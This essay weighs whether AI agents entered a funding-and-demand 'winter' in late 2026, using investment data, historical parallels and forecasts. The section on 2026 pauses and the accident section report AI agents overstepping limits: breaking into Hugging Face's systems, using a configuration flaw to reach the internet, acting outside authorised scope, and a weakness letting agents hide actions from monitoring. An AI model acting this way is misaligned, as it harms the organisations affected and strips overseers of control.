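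All these tests have a definite closing date, which the proposed definition lacks. The definition's advantage is that it distinguishes a crash in share prices from a loss of customers.

### The late 1980s and December 2026

The expert-systems collapse probably meets both required conditions. Symbolics' product revenue fell 45% in two years while its rivals failed or left the market, and DARPA cut its AI funding deeply. Histories of the period don't give total AI investment, so it is uncertain whether it fell by half. The sharp drop in conference attendance almost certainly meets the research condition. The capability condition can't be applied because nothing comparable to a time horizon existed.

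The definition works less well for the 1960s and 1970s. The American agencies that funded machine translation were also its intended customers, so one decision could remove both demand and funding.

At the start of December 2026, agents met neither required condition:

| Condition | Position in early December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the latest quarter | No |
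| Funding | Third-quarter venture funding for AI was almost twice that of a year earlier | No |
| Capability | OpenAI's results imply growth of about 55% a year in the 80% horizon | No |
| Research activity | Complete figures for the year are not out | Unknown |

The funding figure comes from International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). AI companies took $102 billion of the $159 billion that start-ups raised worldwide in the third quarter, or 64%, up from half of about $104 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald also finds that the four largest cloud companies spent 22% more on capital projects in the third quarter than in the second.

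However, fewer companies shared the money. CB Insights counted 21.4% fewer AI deals in the first nine months than a year earlier, and National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) reports that several companies had postponed going public. These figures end in September, before the fall in technology shares. Both required conditions need a year of data, so if a winter began in autumn 2026, nobody could confirm it until autumn 2027.

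### Why the pauses of 2026 were not a winter

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run. It said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to strengthen its safeguards, and that this did not halt all its research. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

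OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training and internal use of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had meanwhile reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

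The companies slowed down deliberately because they could not control their agents well enough, though they still had customers and money. The pauses were short. Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* requires a pause in capability gains of at least 12 months worldwide, but OpenAI's two pauses of RL training lasted 25 days in total, and other companies could keep training.

Short pauses can still distort a trend. Suppose a company's best horizon normally doubles every 122 days (four months), but training stops for 25 of them. The company makes only 97 days' worth of progress, so an observer would calculate a doubling time of about 153 days (five months). Measured over a full year, the same pause would lengthen the apparent doubling time by only about nine days. OpenAI probably lost less progress than this, since some research continued.

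By contrast, if a company finishes a model in October but shelves it until February, a chart of public models shows four months without progress and then a sudden jump. If the company never releases the model, the improvement appears only when a successor comes out. Safeguards can also lower a public model's score by making it refuse some tasks. METR's guidelines count these refusals as spurious failures.

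Plotting models by the date they finished training would remove much of the distortion, but it would require access to unreleased models, which METR had when it investigated Anthropic. Analysts with only public data could mark the pauses on their charts and avoid drawing conclusions from periods of only a few months.

### If agents stop improving

A winter could begin if new models did no better than old ones on customers' own work. Companies running trials in the hope of a better model would end them. Others would compare a full year of bills with what agents had saved them and cut back, which many of Anthropic's customers can do at any time. AI companies would then miss their revenue forecasts, investors would offer less money, and smaller training budgets would make it harder for models to start improving again.

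Falling prices would make this worse. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. As models improve, many customers move to newer, more expensive ones. If improvement stopped but prices kept falling fivefold a year, customers would have to use five times as much each year to keep revenue level.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke to The Guardian about the financial side of this route, according to Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. Bengio saw a "clear possibility" of an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. He thought such a difficulty could cause a real crash, because many of the people investing trillions expect advances to continue at about the current pace.

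The earliest sign would be an 80% horizon that stays flat on more than one set of tasks. After that, existing customers would stop increasing their use, and companies would compete on price for the same work. On OpenAI's research tasks, the implied 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the 50% horizon, which hints at the first sign. In late 2026 there was no industry-wide evidence of the other two.

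### If the financing fails

Money could also run out while agents improve. Lenders and shareholders would first demand a higher return. Cloud companies whose spending exceeds their income would have to accept those terms or cancel data centres. AI companies would then get less computing power, and those that had been selling below cost would raise their prices or close.

AI start-ups would suffer first. *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), by a venture investor, contrasts them with the software companies that survived the 2022 downturn by cutting staff. AI start-ups have few employees and spend almost everything on chips, so they can't cut staff and wait for investors to return. They would have to raise money at a lower valuation or go bankrupt. Many are also customers of the large AI companies, so their failure would reduce demand for those companies' products.

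The same money also circulates between chip makers, cloud companies and shareholders. Martin (2026) reports in *تراجع حمى الذكاء الاصطناعي في الأسواق* that, according to Deutsche Bank, American companies buy chips from Asia, the exporting countries invest much of the income in American shares, and higher share prices help companies pay for more chips. South Korea's chip trade surplus alone was close to $250 billion. If chip orders fell, less of this money would flow into American shares.

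A large cut in AI investment would reach ordinary customers through the wider economy. NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?* (2026), citing the broker Jefferies, attributes 1.39 percentage points of America's 2.1% economic growth over the year to September to AI investment. If nothing had replaced that investment, growth would have been about 0.7%. Companies in a weak economy tend to cut their software budgets, even for products that work.

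Several early signs of this route had already appeared. Jefferies found that investors had demanded higher returns on Amazon's, Alphabet's and Meta's bonds since October. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta was considering $95 billion. According to CNA (2026), fund managers in Bank of America's November survey ranked an AI bubble as the greatest risk to markets, followed by a debt crisis at a large cloud company.

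Demand, however, had not fallen. Amazon's cloud revenue, for example, was up 39% in a year. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) concludes that investors had stopped doubting demand and were asking whether companies could afford to borrow and build enough, and find enough power, to meet it. If investment fell but customers' spending held up, that would be a crash for investors but would not meet the definition of an agentic winter.

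### If an accident or a law stops deployment

A serious accident could turn customers against agents that still worked well. If a bank's agent deleted records or sent payments to the wrong accounts, other banks might withdraw their agents' access to payment systems until they understood the cause. Insurers could stop covering such losses, and a regulator could require a person to approve every action. Agents would then save much less labour, customers would buy fewer of them, and investors would move to other products.

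Cruise shows how long the process can take. California suspended its permits within weeks of the accident, but General Motors kept funding the company for another 14 months. The case also shows that an accident at one company doesn't necessarily stop its competitors, since Waymo went on to expand.

This is the route most likely to lead to a winter in agents alone. A chatbot that can't delete records or send money would be largely unaffected, whereas a shortage of finance would affect both chatbots and agents. Early signs would include customers removing permissions from their agents, insurers excluding agents' actions from coverage, and lawmakers restricting autonomous action rather than AI in general.

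The incidents of 2026 had gone partway in this direction. The Straits Times reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

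AI shares fell worldwide in September after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and other industry leaders agreed. Chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network. Customers did not abandon agents on a scale visible in the revenue figures.

### Forecasts of a winter

Forecasts range from 5% to more than 80%, largely because they concern different events:

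| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *The prospect of an AI winter*, 2023 | Annual AI investment falls by at least half by 2030 | 5% |
| Manifold, September 2025 | Deliberate worldwide pause of at least 12 months by the end of 2030 | 24% |
| Manifold, April 2026 | AI bubble bursts before 2028, with press agreement | 39% |
| Manifold, spring 2026 | 35% fall in technology shares within ten trading days, by March 2028 | 43% |

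The highest estimate comes from a commenter on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, who sees at least an 80% chance that AI investment and share prices will begin a large fall within five years and that it will last three months or more. The commenter calls this an AI winter and argues that the industry can't keep investing over $600 billion a year for its present returns. Three months would be far too short to count as a winter under the definition proposed above.

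Some of the market prices deserve little weight because they come from a few dozen people trading with play money. A 43% chance of a 35% fall in ten days looks much too high. The 5% estimate has a different weakness, which is that it dates from 2023, before AI companies had committed to such large purchases. It rested on the argument that investors would keep paying for a technology that produced impressive results, even in a downturn. The first serious test of that argument came in the autumn of 2026 and was still in progress.

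Cahn expects the fall in share prices to continue but thinks agents are improving quickly, citing recent demonstrations of chip design and hardware engineering. He invests in AI start-ups, so he stands to gain from optimism about the technology, though less from predicting that many start-ups will fail. The NDTV Profit column forecasts that funding will dry up in 2027 and leave a handful of large companies.

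Soon after Google released Gemini 3, Bengio called a stall in progress "a minority scenario." His forecast was about capability, so it doesn't rule out a financial crash.

None of these is a forecast of an agentic winter as defined here, which requires a long fall in both funding and customers' spending. Such a winter must be less likely than a long fall in funding, unless a fall in funding would be certain to come with a long fall in spending.
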